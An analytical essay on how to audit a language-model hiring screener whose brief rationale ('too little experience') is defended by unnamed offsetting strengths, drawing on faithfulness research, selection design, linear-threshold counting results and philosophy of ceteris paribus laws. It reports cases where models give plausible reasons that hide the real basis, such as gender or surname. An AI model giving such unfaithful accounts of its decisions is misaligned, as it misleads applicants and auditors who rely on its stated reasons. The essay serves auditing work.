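# Holistic justification: can a stated reason be refuted if unstated strengths may offset it?

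## How a holistic defence answers a charge of inconsistency

Employers, universities and lenders often make decisions about people by weighing many facts at once, then give a short reason for the result. A justification is holistic if it appeals to that whole weighing rather than to any single fact. People defended decisions this way long before computers, but the practice raises a new difficulty for organisations that screen applicants with large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it. Such a model processes an applicant's file and returns a verdict with a sentence or two of explanation. Anyone checking the explanation has to work out what would show it to be false.

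Suppose a model screens two applicants for the same job. Applicant R has 4 years of experience and a test score of 4. The model rejects R, and the stated reason is "too little experience". Applicant B has 1 year of experience, and the model accepts B.

R hears about B and complains, relying on a consistency test, which checks whether the decision-maker applied the reason stated in one case the same way in other cases. R takes the stated reason as a standard (4 years is too little for this job), looks for other applicants with 4 years or less, and checks what happened to them. B falls further short of the standard than R does, and B got in. R could argue that the stated reason is false, because R was rejected for something other than experience, or that it is true but the model applied the standard to R and not to B. R cannot tell from the test alone which of these happened.

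The system's defender has a ready answer. Nobody claimed that experience was the only thing that mattered. B had strengths elsewhere in the file, perhaps a better test score or a more relevant degree, and these made up for the missing years, while R had nothing comparable. A strength that outweighs the weakness named in a rationale is a compensating factor, and it is unstated if the rationale does not mention it. The holistic defence is the reply that compensating factors in the whole file explain an apparent inconsistency. (The word "holistic" has another use in admissions. *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'* (2025), a study of how language models treat socioeconomic background in college admission, applies it to explanations that appeal to fairness or adversity. The holistic defence needs no such appeal.)

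The holistic defence concedes that "too little experience" was not the whole reason, and that a fuller version would be closer to "too little experience for someone whose other marks are no better than these". Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, call an explanation incomplete if it omits a factor that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites a factor that did not. In their terms, the defender admits that the explanation was incomplete in order to deny that it was unsound.

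### What a written reason is evidence of

A rationale is the reason a decision-maker states for one decision. Rationales from screening models tend to be short because prompt writers ask for short ones. The template in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) supplies a job description and a résumé and allows one or two sentences of reasoning before a yes or a no. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), another hiring study, specifies two or three sentences, and the admissions prompt in *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'* caps the explanation at five. A résumé can hold dozens of facts, so even an accurate rationale of that length leaves out nearly all of them, and an omission is not a sign of bad faith.

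A rationale is faithful if it reports the factors that produced the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Their example is a system with an extra component that writes explanations and is trained on examples of explanatory text. This training rewards text that resembles a good explanation, whether or not it reflects the computation behind the decision.

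In today's language models, one network produces both the verdict and the rationale, often with the rationale first, so the two are less separate than in that illustration. But the worry remains, because the model can write a fluent rationale whatever the basis for its verdict. If R's surname had been the deciding factor, the model could have written a sentence about experience just as easily.

An older hiring example, which Luo and colleagues reproduce from *Walk the Talk?* (Matton and colleagues, 2025), shows how this can look in practice. The experimenters asked GPT-3.5, a long-superseded model, which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse: a 54-year-old man who was intelligent and compassionate, or a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and was good at solving problems. Over 100 trials, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. When the experimenters swapped the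 genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. In its explanations, the model cited traits and skills in most trials, and age in most trials, but never gender. It credited the younger candidate's problem-solving in one explanation and, after the swap, the older candidate's life experience in another, and either explanation would seem plausible to someone who read it on its own.

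A model's rationale carries some information about how the model decides. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how far a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer to predict its answer to a similar question. The observers were five other language models. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the explanations removed, on balance, between 11% and 37% of the errors that the observers would otherwise have made. But for roughly 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five observers predicted wrongly. More direct tests also gave partial support. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, found only partial agreement between the factor a model names and the factor that best accounts for its choices. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*,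 got mixed results from supplying the fact that a model had cited as missing. R's complaint, however, concerns one decision, and an average over thousands does not settle whether this particular rationale is misleading.

People may give rationales more credit than that. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) reports the effect on trust in its title, and its materials include a hiring task with scores for education and experience.

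The consistency test is also limited, since it does not reveal the model's internal process either. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that tests comparing a model's outputs with one another measure self-consistency, and that measuring faithfulness would require examining the process that produced those outputs. If R's rationale and B's acceptance are inconsistent, R has found something that needs explaining but does not yet know what drove either decision.

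### Why the defence is often true

Letting strengths offset weaknesses is a standard way to design a selection process, so the holistic defence cannot be dismissed as relying on an unusual practice. Iowa State University's *Compensatory versus multiple-hurdle selection simulation* describes the two main options. In a compensatory system, the employer combines an applicant's scores into one composite and applies a cutoff to it, so a high score on one measure can make up for a low score on another. In a multiple-hurdle system, the applicant must pass a separate cutoff on each measure or at each stage.

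Ock and Oswald (2018) compared compensatory selection with hurdles in simulations and found that, in most conditions, compensatory selection had higher overall utility and picked people with better expected performance. They also observe that practitioners may prefer hurdles because giving every test to every applicant is slow and expensive. Spector gives another reason for hurdles in *Equations or Hurdles in Selection*. If a job needs six critical skills, an applicant who is superb at one may get hired under a compensatory system despite lacking another that the job requires. Letting strengths offset weaknesses is therefore a respectable practice, and often the better one, but one cannot assume that a given employer does it.

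The rationale's wording fits two readings, and the difference matters a great deal to R. If "too little experience" means that 4 years is below a minimum, then B's 1 year is below it too, and no test score can reconcile the two verdicts. If experience is one entry in a total, then a properly working system would reject R and accept B, provided B's other entries are high enough.

An employer who builds a selection process by hand has to choose between these designs. *Strategy Design Services*, from the US Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's personnel agency, lists how to combine scores among the things a hiring agency must determine. When a prompt contains only a job description, a résumé and a request for a yes or a no, the model's behaviour settles that question by default.

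In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) audited four models on 210 artificial résumés. One model, MiniMax-M3, gave a software engineer's résumé an average score of 72.0 out of 100. When the researchers removed three qualifications that the job description listed as required, the average fell to 59.5, yet the model shortlisted both versions every time they asked for a plain verdict. The model treated those qualifications as factors to weigh, at most, whatever the employer meant by "required".

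The difference between R's treatment and B's therefore proves nothing by itself against the stated reason. But it does not support the defence either, because models also treat applicants differently for reasons unrelated to their strengths. In the same audit, all four models picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. Roy and colleagues found no significant association between scores and the category of surname they tested, but some individual scores were far apart. One model gave 55 and 78 to two versions of a résumé with different surnames and identical qualifications, so no compensating factor can explain the gap. Hidden strengths are one of several possible explanations for B's success, and the defender has not yet given a reason to prefer that one.

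### What could count against the stated reason

Now suppose the defender need not name B's strengths. An auditor finds that the model accepted a third applicant with 2 years of experience, and the defender replies that this applicant had strengths too. The auditor then finds that the model rejected a fourth applicant, who had 6 years, for too little experience. The defender replies that the rest of the file was so weak that even 6 years could not make up for it. Each reply may be true, but the defender could have given it without opening the file.

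A claim is falsifiable if it rules out at least one possible observation. It is unclear what "The model rejected R for too little experience" rules out if the defender can attribute any exception, such as the acceptance of someone like B, to strengths that nobody has to name. The claim might still rule out accepting an applicant with less experience than R and no advantage in any other respect. But a résumé is free text, and there is no closed list of ways in which one can be better than another.

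The holistic defence is unavailable in a dilemma that Mayne and colleagues gave to GPT-5.2, in which a vehicle would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight on, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. With the genders swapped, it chose to swerve. Only the genders had changed, so nobody can defend the stated principle by pointing to another difference between the cases. Real applicants rarely differ in only one respect. R and B differ in many ways, and any of those differences might be a compensating factor.

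The same latitude leaves room for prejudice. eCampusOntario's *5.14 Combining The Test Results Information*, a textbook chapter on hiring, warns that when interviewers choose based on their own perception of candidates' strengths, biases about age, race or gender may determine who gets the job. An interviewer who chose out of bias could offer the same holistic defence as one who did not.

There are three main remedies. The defender could be required to name the strengths that offset B's short experience, so that others can look for them in B's file and in the files of people the model rejected. The operator, meaning the organisation that uses the screening system to decide about people, could adopt pre-registered weights: it would record how much each factor counts before seeing any file, and commit to applying those weights. Or a court or regulator could place the burden of proof on the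 operator, so that the operator loses if the evidence does not settle whether B had such strengths, though this would not in itself make the defence easier to test.

The harm to R is partly practical. If experience was the obstacle, R should get more of it. But if B got in on a test score, R might do better to study for the test, and could spend years on the wrong thing if the rationale leaves the score out. R also has little more than a few words to go on when deciding whether to contest the rejection.

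An auditor, who may have thousands of files and no view of the model's internal workings, needs a test that a faulty system would fail. The operator fears that the test will be too strict. If every difference in treatment counted as proof of inconsistency, even an operator that weighed its applicants properly would fail. A US federal agency cannot pass this problem on to the system's vendor, because OPM holds the agency responsible for ensuring that its assessments meet the legal criteria.

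A court may have to decide whether to believe the rationale. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation, because the judge's belief has legal consequences. A court hearing R's complaint would be in a similar position, with the added difficulty that the operator can answer each doubt about the stated reason by pointing to the rest of B's file.

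## What a stated reason rules out, formally

The holistic defence is so hard to refute because "rejected for too little experience" commits the operator to very little. How little depends on how the phrase is read. There are at least three readings, and different evidence would refute each.

### Three readings of "too little experience"

On the cut-off reading, the job requires a minimum number of years, and R's 4 years fall below it. One accepted applicant with 4 years or less refutes this claim, so B's acceptance is enough to refute it, whatever B's test score.

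*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) calls the relevant property sufficiency. If a system justifies a verdict by citing a feature of a case, every other case with that feature should get the same verdict, and the paper measures sufficiency as the share that do. It distinguishes this from consistency, which requires only that cases with the same explanation get the same verdict. A screening model could easily score perfectly on consistency, since it is unlikely to write "too little experience" next to an acceptance. Sufficiency is more demanding because an accepted candidate with the same lack of experience counts against the explanation, whatever the model wrote about that candidate.

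Some explanations meet the stricter standard. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) describes an algorithm that searches for rules with no exceptions in the existing record. For one borrower, it returned conditions that 700 earlier cases also met, and the risk model had rated all 700 high risk. The rule is falsifiable because a future case could meet the conditions without being rated high risk.

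On the but-for reading, R would have been accepted with more experience and an otherwise identical file. B's acceptance has no bearing on this, because B's file differs from R's in other ways. Testing the claim requires adding years of experience to R's file, leaving everything else unchanged, and running the model again. If the model still rejects R at every realistic number of years, the claim is false.

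In machine learning, a counterfactual explanation is the nearest case that would have received the opposite verdict. Such explanations can be very informative. *XAudit* (2022) considers an auditor who wants to know whether a classifier is sensitive to a particular feature. If the classifier is linear (it adds up weighted features and applies a cut-off) and each answer comes with a counterfactual, the auditor needs only one query. This is because the shortest route from a rejected file to the cut-off changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so a feature that doesn't change has a weight of zero. But that auditor receives a complete alternative file, whereas R receives a phrase that leaves open how many more years would have been enough.

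The weakest reading is that experience carries some weight in the total, and R's was low enough to hurt. B's success does not refute this. A single rerun in which extra years of experience leave the verdict on R unchanged does not refute it either, since R's total may have risen and still fallen short. Refuting it takes a pattern, such as a long series of edits in which added experience never changes a verdict, or a set of decisions that no positive weight on experience could have produced. Dasgupta and colleagues note a related problem with explanations that list the importance of each feature. These often have no stated scope, so it is unclear which other cases they apply to.

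A defender who wants to keep something like a cut-off can instead narrow it to applicants whose other marks are no better than R's. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, show how this kind of narrowing makes explanations harder for an outsider to audit. They treat an explanation as a simple rule together with a region of cases in which the rule should hold. If the region contains only the case in question, the rule fits perfectly but adds no information beyond the verdict. They prove that an audit needs more cases when the regions are smaller, and argue that with many features the regions are usually too small for any realistic number of cases to be enough. One of their motivating examples is a company that screens job applications and wants its explanations to look fair.

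They studied explanations with explicit boundaries, not sentences written by language models. R's position is probably worse because "too little experience" has no boundary, so the defender can draw one after hearing which cases the auditor has found.

### A score with room for everything unstated

An additive model multiplies each factor by a fixed weight, adds the results and accepts applicants whose total is above a cut-off. It is the simplest version of the compensatory system that employers already use. To represent the holistic defence, it needs one more term, for everything in the file that the defender has not named:

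$$S_i = w_E E_i + w_T T_i + u_i$$

Here $E_i$ is applicant $i$'s years of experience, $T_i$ is the test score, and $w_E$ and $w_T$ are their weights. The free term $u_i$ covers everything unstated. The model accepts the applicant if $S_i$ exceeds the cut-off $c$.

If nothing restricts the free term, any weights can reproduce every decision. With a weight of 10 on experience, 0 on the test and a cut-off of 30, R has 40 points and B has 10 before the free term is added, which would reverse both decisions. Setting R's free term to −20 and B's to +30 gives totals of 20 and 40, which match the decisions. The same adjustment works for any number of applicants and any other weights, including a weight of zero on experience. So the decisions are not evidence for or against the claim that experience mattered.

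Economists have run into a version of this problem with quantal response equilibrium, a model of how people play games. The model adds a random disturbance to each option's payoff, and players choose whichever option then looks best. It had become popular because it fitted experimental results well. In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) prove that it can fit any pattern of choice frequencies in a single game, even if the disturbances average zero and are independent across options.

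With two options, the construction gives the worse one an occasional bonus large enough to make it the better one. The bonus arrives exactly as often as people choose that option, and a penalty the rest of the time keeps the average adjustment at zero. Since this works for any choice frequencies, a good fit is informative only to the extent that the modeller's added assumptions rule something out.

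Haile and colleagues wrote about frequencies in laboratory games. The free term in a hiring score is even more flexible because it can take a new value for every applicant. Haile and colleagues also say that their result makes the equilibrium idea difficult to test but is not an objection to the idea itself, and the same is true of the free term and holistic weighing.

The mildest restriction one could add is that identical files get identical free terms. This rules out only one kind of observation, two identical files with different verdicts, because files that differ by a single word may still have very different free terms. A language model that samples its output at random could fail even this test by accepting a file on one run and rejecting it on the next. But that would be evidence of noise, and would not show that the stated reason was wrong.

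The restriction is more useful if the free term may depend only on qualifications. The two résumés in the audit by Roy and colleagues that differed only in surname then count as identical, so the gap between their scores is a violation. One could also cap the size of the free term, which amounts to asking how large a hidden strength would have to be to offset the stated reason.

### Two excuses that cannot both be true

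If the defender must name the offsetting strengths and count each named factor the same way for everyone, the free term drops out of the formula. The weights are the same for every applicant, and they are positive, so more experience or a higher score never hurts.

Suppose the defender names only the test score, and B's score turns out to be 6. The auditor then finds another accepted applicant, A, who has plenty of experience but did badly on the test.

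| Applicant | Years of experience | Test score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 4 | 4 | Rejected |
| B | 1 | 6 | Accepted |
| A | 6 | 1 | Accepted |

The defender says that B's test score made up for the missing years. For this to be true, B's total has to be higher than R's:

$$w_E + 6w_T > 4w_E + 4w_T, \quad \text{so} \quad w_T > 1.5\,w_E$$

A weight of 1 on experience and 2 on the test will do. B gets 13 points and R gets 12.

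The defender also says that A's experience made up for the poor test score. That requires

$$6w_E + w_T > 4w_E + 4w_T, \quad \text{so} \quad w_E > 1.5\,w_T$$

Here a weight of 2 on experience and 1 on the test is enough, since A then beats R by 13 to 12. Each excuse can be true by itself, but not both, because each weight would then have to be more than one and a half times the other, which is impossible for positive numbers. Changing the cut-off does not remove the contradiction, since the cut-off appears in neither inequality.

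Averaging the two accepted files, A and B, also shows this. Their average has 3.5 years and a score of 3.5. If A and B are both above the cut-off, their average is too, because its total lies midway between theirs. R has 4 years and a score of 4, which is better on both factors, so R must also be above the cut-off, but the model rejected it.

No pair of these applicants looks suspicious. R has more experience than B but a lower test score, and less experience than A but a higher test score. Comparing applicants two at a time, as R's original complaint did, would never have revealed the contradiction.

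The averaging argument generalises to any number of files and factors. Call any weighted average of files a mixture. Non-negative weights and a cut-off that reproduce all the verdicts exist exactly when no mixture of rejected files is at least as good, on every factor, as some mixture of accepted files. Such a pair of mixtures rules out the weights by the reasoning just given for A, B and R. The converse, that such a pair must exist if no weights work, is harder to prove. It follows from the theorems of the alternative, a family of results that Ball (2023), in *A Unified Theorem of the Alternative for Linear Inequalities*, combines into one theorem with 60 special cases. The special case needed here is named after Ville.

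In Ball's terms, the mixtures certify that the system of inequalities has no solution. An auditor who claims that no weights fit can publish the mixtures, and anyone, including the operator, can check them with a calculator. The auditor can find them with linear programming, a standard computing method that handles large systems of inequalities.

The contradiction shows that at least one of these claims is false: that the factors combine by addition, that the weights are positive and the same for everyone, and that nothing else counted. It doesn't show which one, so the defender can still respond by rejecting any of them. Haile and colleagues make the corresponding point about their equilibrium model, where a bad fit is evidence against the model only to the extent that one trusts the assumptions that made it testable.

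### Ways out of the contradiction

The defender could give up addition. Suppose the model accepts anyone who reaches 5 on either factor. A qualifies on experience, B qualifies on the test, and R, with 4 and 4, does not qualify on either. This rule rewards an applicant's single best mark, and it fits all three cases. It is not a silly rule, since an employer might prefer specialists to all-rounders. It even makes R's rationale true on the but-for reading, because a fifth year would have got R in. (So would a fifth point on the test, which the rationale omits.)

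Allowing rules like this one makes the test much weaker. If more of a factor never hurts but the factors may combine in any way, the auditor can no longer use mixtures to refute a stated reason, and must find a single rejected file that is at least as good as a single accepted file on every named factor.

Negative weights can also reproduce the three verdicts. R's two marks add up to 8, while A's and B's each add up to 7, so a rule that accepts only totals below 7.5 accepts A and B and rejects R. Few employers would want to defend a rule that penalises experience and test scores. For some factors, however, it is debatable whether more is better. An employer may see long experience as a sign that someone is overqualified and will soon leave.

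The defender's most natural response is to name another factor, such as references. Suppose R's references deserve 1 point and A's and B's deserve 5 each. With equal weights on all three factors, R then has 9 points and A and B have 12 each, which removes the contradiction.

Naming the offsetting strength makes the defence easier to refute. "B had other strengths" is almost impossible to check, but "B had excellent references" is a claim about B's file that could be false. It also commits the defender to giving the same credit to every other applicant with excellent references. Both gains depend on the list of factors being short and closed. If the defender can name a new factor for each awkward case, the free term returns in another form, and the claim starts to resemble the generalisations with unspecified exceptions that philosophers argue about.

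### How many cases a list of factors can absorb

A result from Cover (1964) helps determine how short the list has to be. In *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, he counted the ways a weighted sum with a cut-off can split a set of points into two groups. Although he was studying pattern-recognition devices, his count depends only on the number of points and the number of adjustable quantities, so it also applies to a list of hiring decisions, whether a person or a language model made them.

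Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short statement and proof of the version that Cover published a year later. Let $p$ be the number of files and $N$ the number of adjustable quantities, which here means one weight for each factor plus the cut-off. There are $2^p$ ways to divide the files into accepted and rejected. The number of these that some choice of weights and cut-off reproduces is

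$$C(p,N) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\binom{p-1}{i}$$

The proof adds one file at a time and counts how many new splits come from each split of the existing files that some weights can reproduce. If the weights can be adjusted to put the new file exactly on the cut-off without changing the old verdicts, a slight further adjustment puts it on either side, so the old split yields two new ones. Otherwise the old verdicts determine the new one, and the old split yields only one. Holding a file exactly on the cut-off uses up one adjustable quantity, so $C(p,N-1)$ of the old splits yield two. This gives the recurrence $C(p+1,N) = C(p,N) + C(p,N-1)$, from which the formula follows.

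With 10 factors, $N$ is 11. For 11 files, the formula gives 2,048, which is every possible split. The defender can therefore explain any set of verdicts on 11 applicants, however the model arrived at them. For 22 files, it gives exactly half of the 4,194,304 possible splits. If the employer tossed a coin for each of 22 applicants, a defender with 10 factors would have an even chance of finding weights that explain every result.

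After that, the defender's chances under the formula fall quickly, to about 2.5% for 33 files and about 0.03% for 44. Cover shows that the turning point is two files per adjustable quantity, and that the drop around it gets steeper as the number of factors grows. An auditor with a few hundred files can therefore severely test any explanation that uses 10 factors. The same files would barely test an explanation that uses 500, and that many factors are easy to find in a stack of résumés.

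The count assumes that the files are in general position, which with two factors means that no three files lie on a straight line. A similar condition applies with more factors. *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) calls this a rather weak condition. Files scored in whole years and whole marks will sometimes break it, but this works against the defender because weights can then reproduce fewer splits, as *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes. A lemma in *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) proves that the formula is an upper limit for any set of points.

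Cover's count also allows negative weights, which the rule applied to the defender above does not. With two factors, the files A, B and R do not lie on a line, so if weights can have either sign, each possible split of the files has some weights that fit it. The actual verdicts fit only with negative weights, which penalise good applicants.

*On the Classification Capability of Sign-Constrained Perceptrons* (Legenstein and Maass, 2008) examines the effect of fixing the signs of the weights in model neurons, whose connections each either excite or inhibit. With 10 factors, fixing the signs lowers the largest number of files that weights can split in every possible way only from 11 to 10. But such sets of files become rare. Among random sets with as many points as factors, the share that non-negative weights could split in every way fell exponentially as the number of factors grew.

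If 10 applicants rank in the same order on every factor, non-negative weights can only divide them at some point in that order, which allows 11 of the 1,024 possible splits. Legenstein and Maass prove that 10 files scored on 10 factors allow every split exactly when some set of positive weights gives them all the same total. In the two-factor case of A and B, who tie at 7 on equal weights, some choice of positive weights and cut-off justifies accepting either of them, both or neither. So the holistic defence can justify the most splits when applicants are about equally good overall and good at different things. Those are also the cases in which an honest employer would find it hardest to say exactly why one person got the job.

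### What fixing the weights adds

So far the defender has been free to choose the weights after seeing the verdicts. Even a defender who names every factor and sticks to the list can do this, so the early cases test nothing. With 10 factors and weights of either sign, the defender can always fit the first 11 verdicts.

Later verdicts may be open too. Cover calls a new case ambiguous if some weights that fit all the earlier cases would accept it and others would reject it. The defender could explain either accepting or rejecting an ambiguous applicant. Cover gives a formula for how often a new case is ambiguous, assuming that every accept/reject split the weights can reproduce is equally likely. With 10 factors, the next applicant is ambiguous about 66% of the time after 22 files, 28% after 44, and 5% after 200. Real applicants may be ambiguous less often, since Cover deliberately left out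 any tendency of similar cases to cluster. He wanted to correct the intuition that a large number of examples determines the weights.

Pre-registered weights remove this freedom from the first file onwards. Suppose the operator had recorded a weight of 1 for experience, 2 for the test and a rule to accept totals of 13 or more. Each verdict can then be predicted before the model gives it. R has 12 points, so the model should reject R, and it does. B has 13, so the model should accept B, and it does. A has 8, so the model should reject A, but it accepts. A's case alone refutes the claim that the system applied those weights.

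Correct predictions also count for more when the weights are recorded beforehand. If the verdicts on 22 applicants were coin tosses, the chance that they would all match those weights would be about 1 in 4 million, while the chance that a defender with 10 factors could find matching weights afterwards would be 1 in 2. An operator whose system follows a fixed rule can therefore benefit from registering it, because a long run of correct predictions is hard to attribute to luck. Such a run would show that the model's verdicts agree with the weighted totals, but not that the model computes those totals internally.

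The logical gain comes from fixing the rule in advance, and the rule need not be additive. An operator that prefers specialists could register "accept anyone who reaches 5 on either factor", which would predict A, B and R correctly. But an operator that registered the additive rule could not switch to this one after the additive rule failed.

Registration would also give R more information than the rationale did. Under the weights of 1 and 2, R was one point short, and either another year of experience or another mark on the test would have closed the gap. On the but-for reading, "too little experience" and "too low a test score" would therefore both be true.

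The operator would need to register the scoring instructions as well as the weights. Years of experience and test scores are already numbers, but someone has to decide how many points a reference letter deserves or whether an internship counts as experience. If that person (or the model itself) assigns the points after forming a view of the applicant, the points can be adjusted to fit that view, which reintroduces the free term. Ideally, someone who does not know the verdict would apply the instructions.

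Fixing the rule also makes its assumptions the operator's own. When the auditor showed that no positive weights fit A, B and R, the defender could reply that only the auditor had assumed that the factors are added up and that there are just two of them. Once the operator has registered a rule, it cannot answer a failed prediction by disowning the rule's assumptions.

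## Claims protected by unspecified exceptions

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about a defence similar to the operator's. Economists hold that when demand for a product rises and supply stays the same, the price goes up. Sometimes it doesn't, because sellers haven't noticed the demand, buyers behave irrationally, or a natural disaster disrupts the market. So economists add "other things being equal" (in Latin, *ceteris paribus*) and say that in those cases other things were not equal.

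Earman and Roberts (1999), in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, use this example to show how little content the law may have once the phrase is added. Without the phrase, the law is false. An economist could try to list the exceptions, but the list seems endless. If the phrase only means "unless something interferes", the law comes close to the claim that the price will rise unless it doesn't. The philosopher Marc Lange described this in 1993 as a dilemma in which the law is either false or empty.

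These philosophers were writing about science, but the same dilemma applies to R's hiring rationale once R treats it as a standard for other applicants. If the standard is a strict minimum, it is false because the model accepted B. It rules out almost nothing if unnamed strengths can justify exceptions.

### Which claims need a list of exceptions

Some of these claims are easy to test without a list of their exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) distinguishes comparative from exclusive laws. Under a comparative law, raising one quantity raises another if everything else stays the same. Under an exclusive law, one thing leads to another if nothing disturbs the process.

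A randomised experiment can test a comparative law even if nobody knows what the other factors are. In screening, an auditor could add years of experience to a randomly chosen half of a large set of files and compare acceptance rates. Apart from random error, the two halves would be alike in references, degrees and every other factor, including those nobody had identified. If the added years made no difference, that would be strong evidence against the claim that experience generally helps. But the experiment would not show whether B's strengths made up for B's missing years. The problem with unlisted exceptions arises in that part of the defence, which is an exclusive claim.

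Even an exclusive claim may be harmless if its author could complete it on request. According to the encyclopedia, Earman, Roberts and Smith call such laws "lazy". A rationale is lazy in this sense if the operator has a written scoring rule but limits rationales to two sentences, since anyone who doubts the rationale can ask for the rule. Other claims can't be completed. The encyclopedia's example is "Birds can fly, other things being equal", because the number of things that might stop a bird from flying is potentially infinite. Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002) suggest that scientists who write "ceteris paribus" are pointing to some more respectable claim. R needs to know whether there is such a claim behind "too little experience". There may not be one if the operator gave the model only a job description and a résumé.

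Lange gives an example of how such a phrase can become an excuse. Someone says she can run a four-minute mile. Each time she fails, she adds a condition she had not mentioned, such as "except on this track" or "except on sunny Tuesdays in March". Listeners soon realise that she has not committed to anything. Lange thinks scientific laws are different, because trained researchers share an understanding of which disturbances count, even though they could never write it all down.

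Earman and Roberts are not persuaded, because astrologers also claim a tacit knowledge of when their rules apply. And if scientists agree after a test that something interfered, they may have quietly changed what counts as interference to suit the new data. Earman and Roberts see no way to rule this out unless someone can say before the test what the law claims. Experienced recruiters might appeal to the same kind of tacit understanding. If they all agree that B's references were good enough, they may be right, but they agreed only after learning that B was accepted.

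### Popper's rule against protective assumptions

Karl Popper discussed this kind of rescue in *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (first published in German in 1934). He concedes that people can save any theory from any observation by adding an assumption, changing a definition, distrusting the experimenter or doubting the theorist's competence. He also concedes that nobody can tell from a theory's logical form whether its supporters will do this. He proposes that scientists adopt a rule against saving their theories in these ways. They may add an assumption only if it makes the theory more testable, so that the theory rules out more than before.

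If we treat R's rationale as the theory, adding "B had other strengths" breaks this rule because it makes the rationale rule out less. Citing B's references specifically comes closer to satisfying the rule, since the defender must then give other applicants the same credit for comparable references.

The defender might say that "experience" always meant relevant experience, and that B's single year was relevant while R's four were not. Popper allows people to change a definition, but the result is a new theory, which they have to test from the beginning. The operator would have to count relevant years in the other files too.

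Even Popper condemned an excuse too quickly. His example of a bad assumption was the Fitzgerald–Lorentz contraction hypothesis, which physicists introduced after an experiment by Michelson and Morley conflicted with their theory. Popper wrote that the hypothesis had no falsifiable consequences. In a later footnote he admits that Adolf Grünbaum had shown this to be a mistake, though he still considers the hypothesis less testable than Einstein's relativity. Whether an assumption is protective is therefore partly a matter of degree, and critics have to work out its consequences before dismissing it.

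Popper also makes an exception that could help the defender. He regards an added assumption as harmless if it concerns a single event, such as the assumption that a measurement nobody can repeat was an error. "B had excellent references" likewise concerns a single file. He adds that a few stray observations do not refute a theory, because refutation requires an effect that others can reproduce. By that standard, R's discovery of one B is not enough. An auditor would want to run B's file again, in case the acceptance was a fluke, and then look for more cases like it. But a defender who needs a new excuse for every case can't rely on this exception for long, because the excuses together amount to a general assumption that there will always be a strength to find.

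### Requiring the strength to explain something else

In 1995, Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey proposed a way to keep laws with open-ended exceptions without making them empty. They compared the phrase "other things being equal" to a cheque, because whoever uses it promises that each exception has an explanation that does not depend on the law. If an exception has no such explanation, the phrase was never a valid defence of the law.

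Earman and Roberts set out the conditions in detail. Take a law under which cases of kind F, other things being equal, have outcome G. Apart from a requirement that F and G be the sort of properties that can appear in laws, there are two main conditions:

- Whenever F occurs without G, some other fact explains why G did not occur, either alone or together with the law. That fact must also explain something further, which neither follows logically from the absence of G nor depends on it causally.
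- In at least one case, either the law helps to explain why G occurred, or there is an independent explanation of this kind for why it did not.

Heat makes metal expand, but in Lange's example, a heated bar may not lengthen if someone is hammering on its ends. The hammering also makes noise and leaves dents, so there is evidence of it besides the bar's unchanged length.

We can adapt Pietroski and Rey's proposal to B's case by letting F be short experience and G be rejection, which makes B's acceptance the exception. The defender's explanation, that B is unusually skilled, is legitimate only if B's skill shows up in something other than the acceptance. B's test score of 6 would meet this condition because B earned it before the model processed the file. The explanation "B was the kind of person we were looking for" would fail it if the only evidence for that claim is that the model accepted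 B.

The causal condition excludes some evidence that employers might want to use. If B gets an excellent review after six months in the job, the review doesn't count, because it depends on B having been hired. The review is some evidence of skill, but R never had the chance to earn one. The condition also excludes a list of B's strengths that the model writes after accepting B, if the model described those facts as strengths because it had accepted B.

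The proposal is attractive to a defender of holistic judgment because it doesn't require anyone to list the possible strengths beforehand. It requires an explanation only when someone finds an exception, though it requires one for every exception found.

But the proposal helps R only if someone produces the explanation. Earman and Roberts's version requires only that a suitable fact exist, so a defender could insist that B's file contains one and say no more. R would then be in the same position as under the original holistic defence. The encyclopedia describes the commitment as a promise to be able to cite the factor, and only that version gives an auditor something to check.

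### How an idle reason can pass

Earman and Roberts reject the proposal with a counterexample, the supposed law that spherical bodies conduct electricity, other things being equal. Many spheres do not, but in each case the body's molecular structure explains why, and it also explains other facts about the body, such as some of its thermal properties. Every exception therefore has an independent explanation, so the supposed law meets the proposal's conditions even though being spherical has nothing to do with conducting electricity.

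The encyclopedia's similar cases include an example from Gerhard Schurz. Under Pietroski and Rey's conditions, it is also a law that, other things being equal, anyone who looks to the right will see a kangaroo. Schurz proved that the conditions make such laws "almost vacuous", because they require little more than that each outcome have a deterministic cause that someone could identify independently. This requirement is too weak because it does not connect the law's condition to its outcome. It is also too strong because some processes are random. Both problems can arise with screening models. If a model always gives the same verdict on the same file, every verdict has a cause, whatever rationale the model writes. If it samples its output at random, it may accept someone by chance, and then no strength in the file explains the exception.

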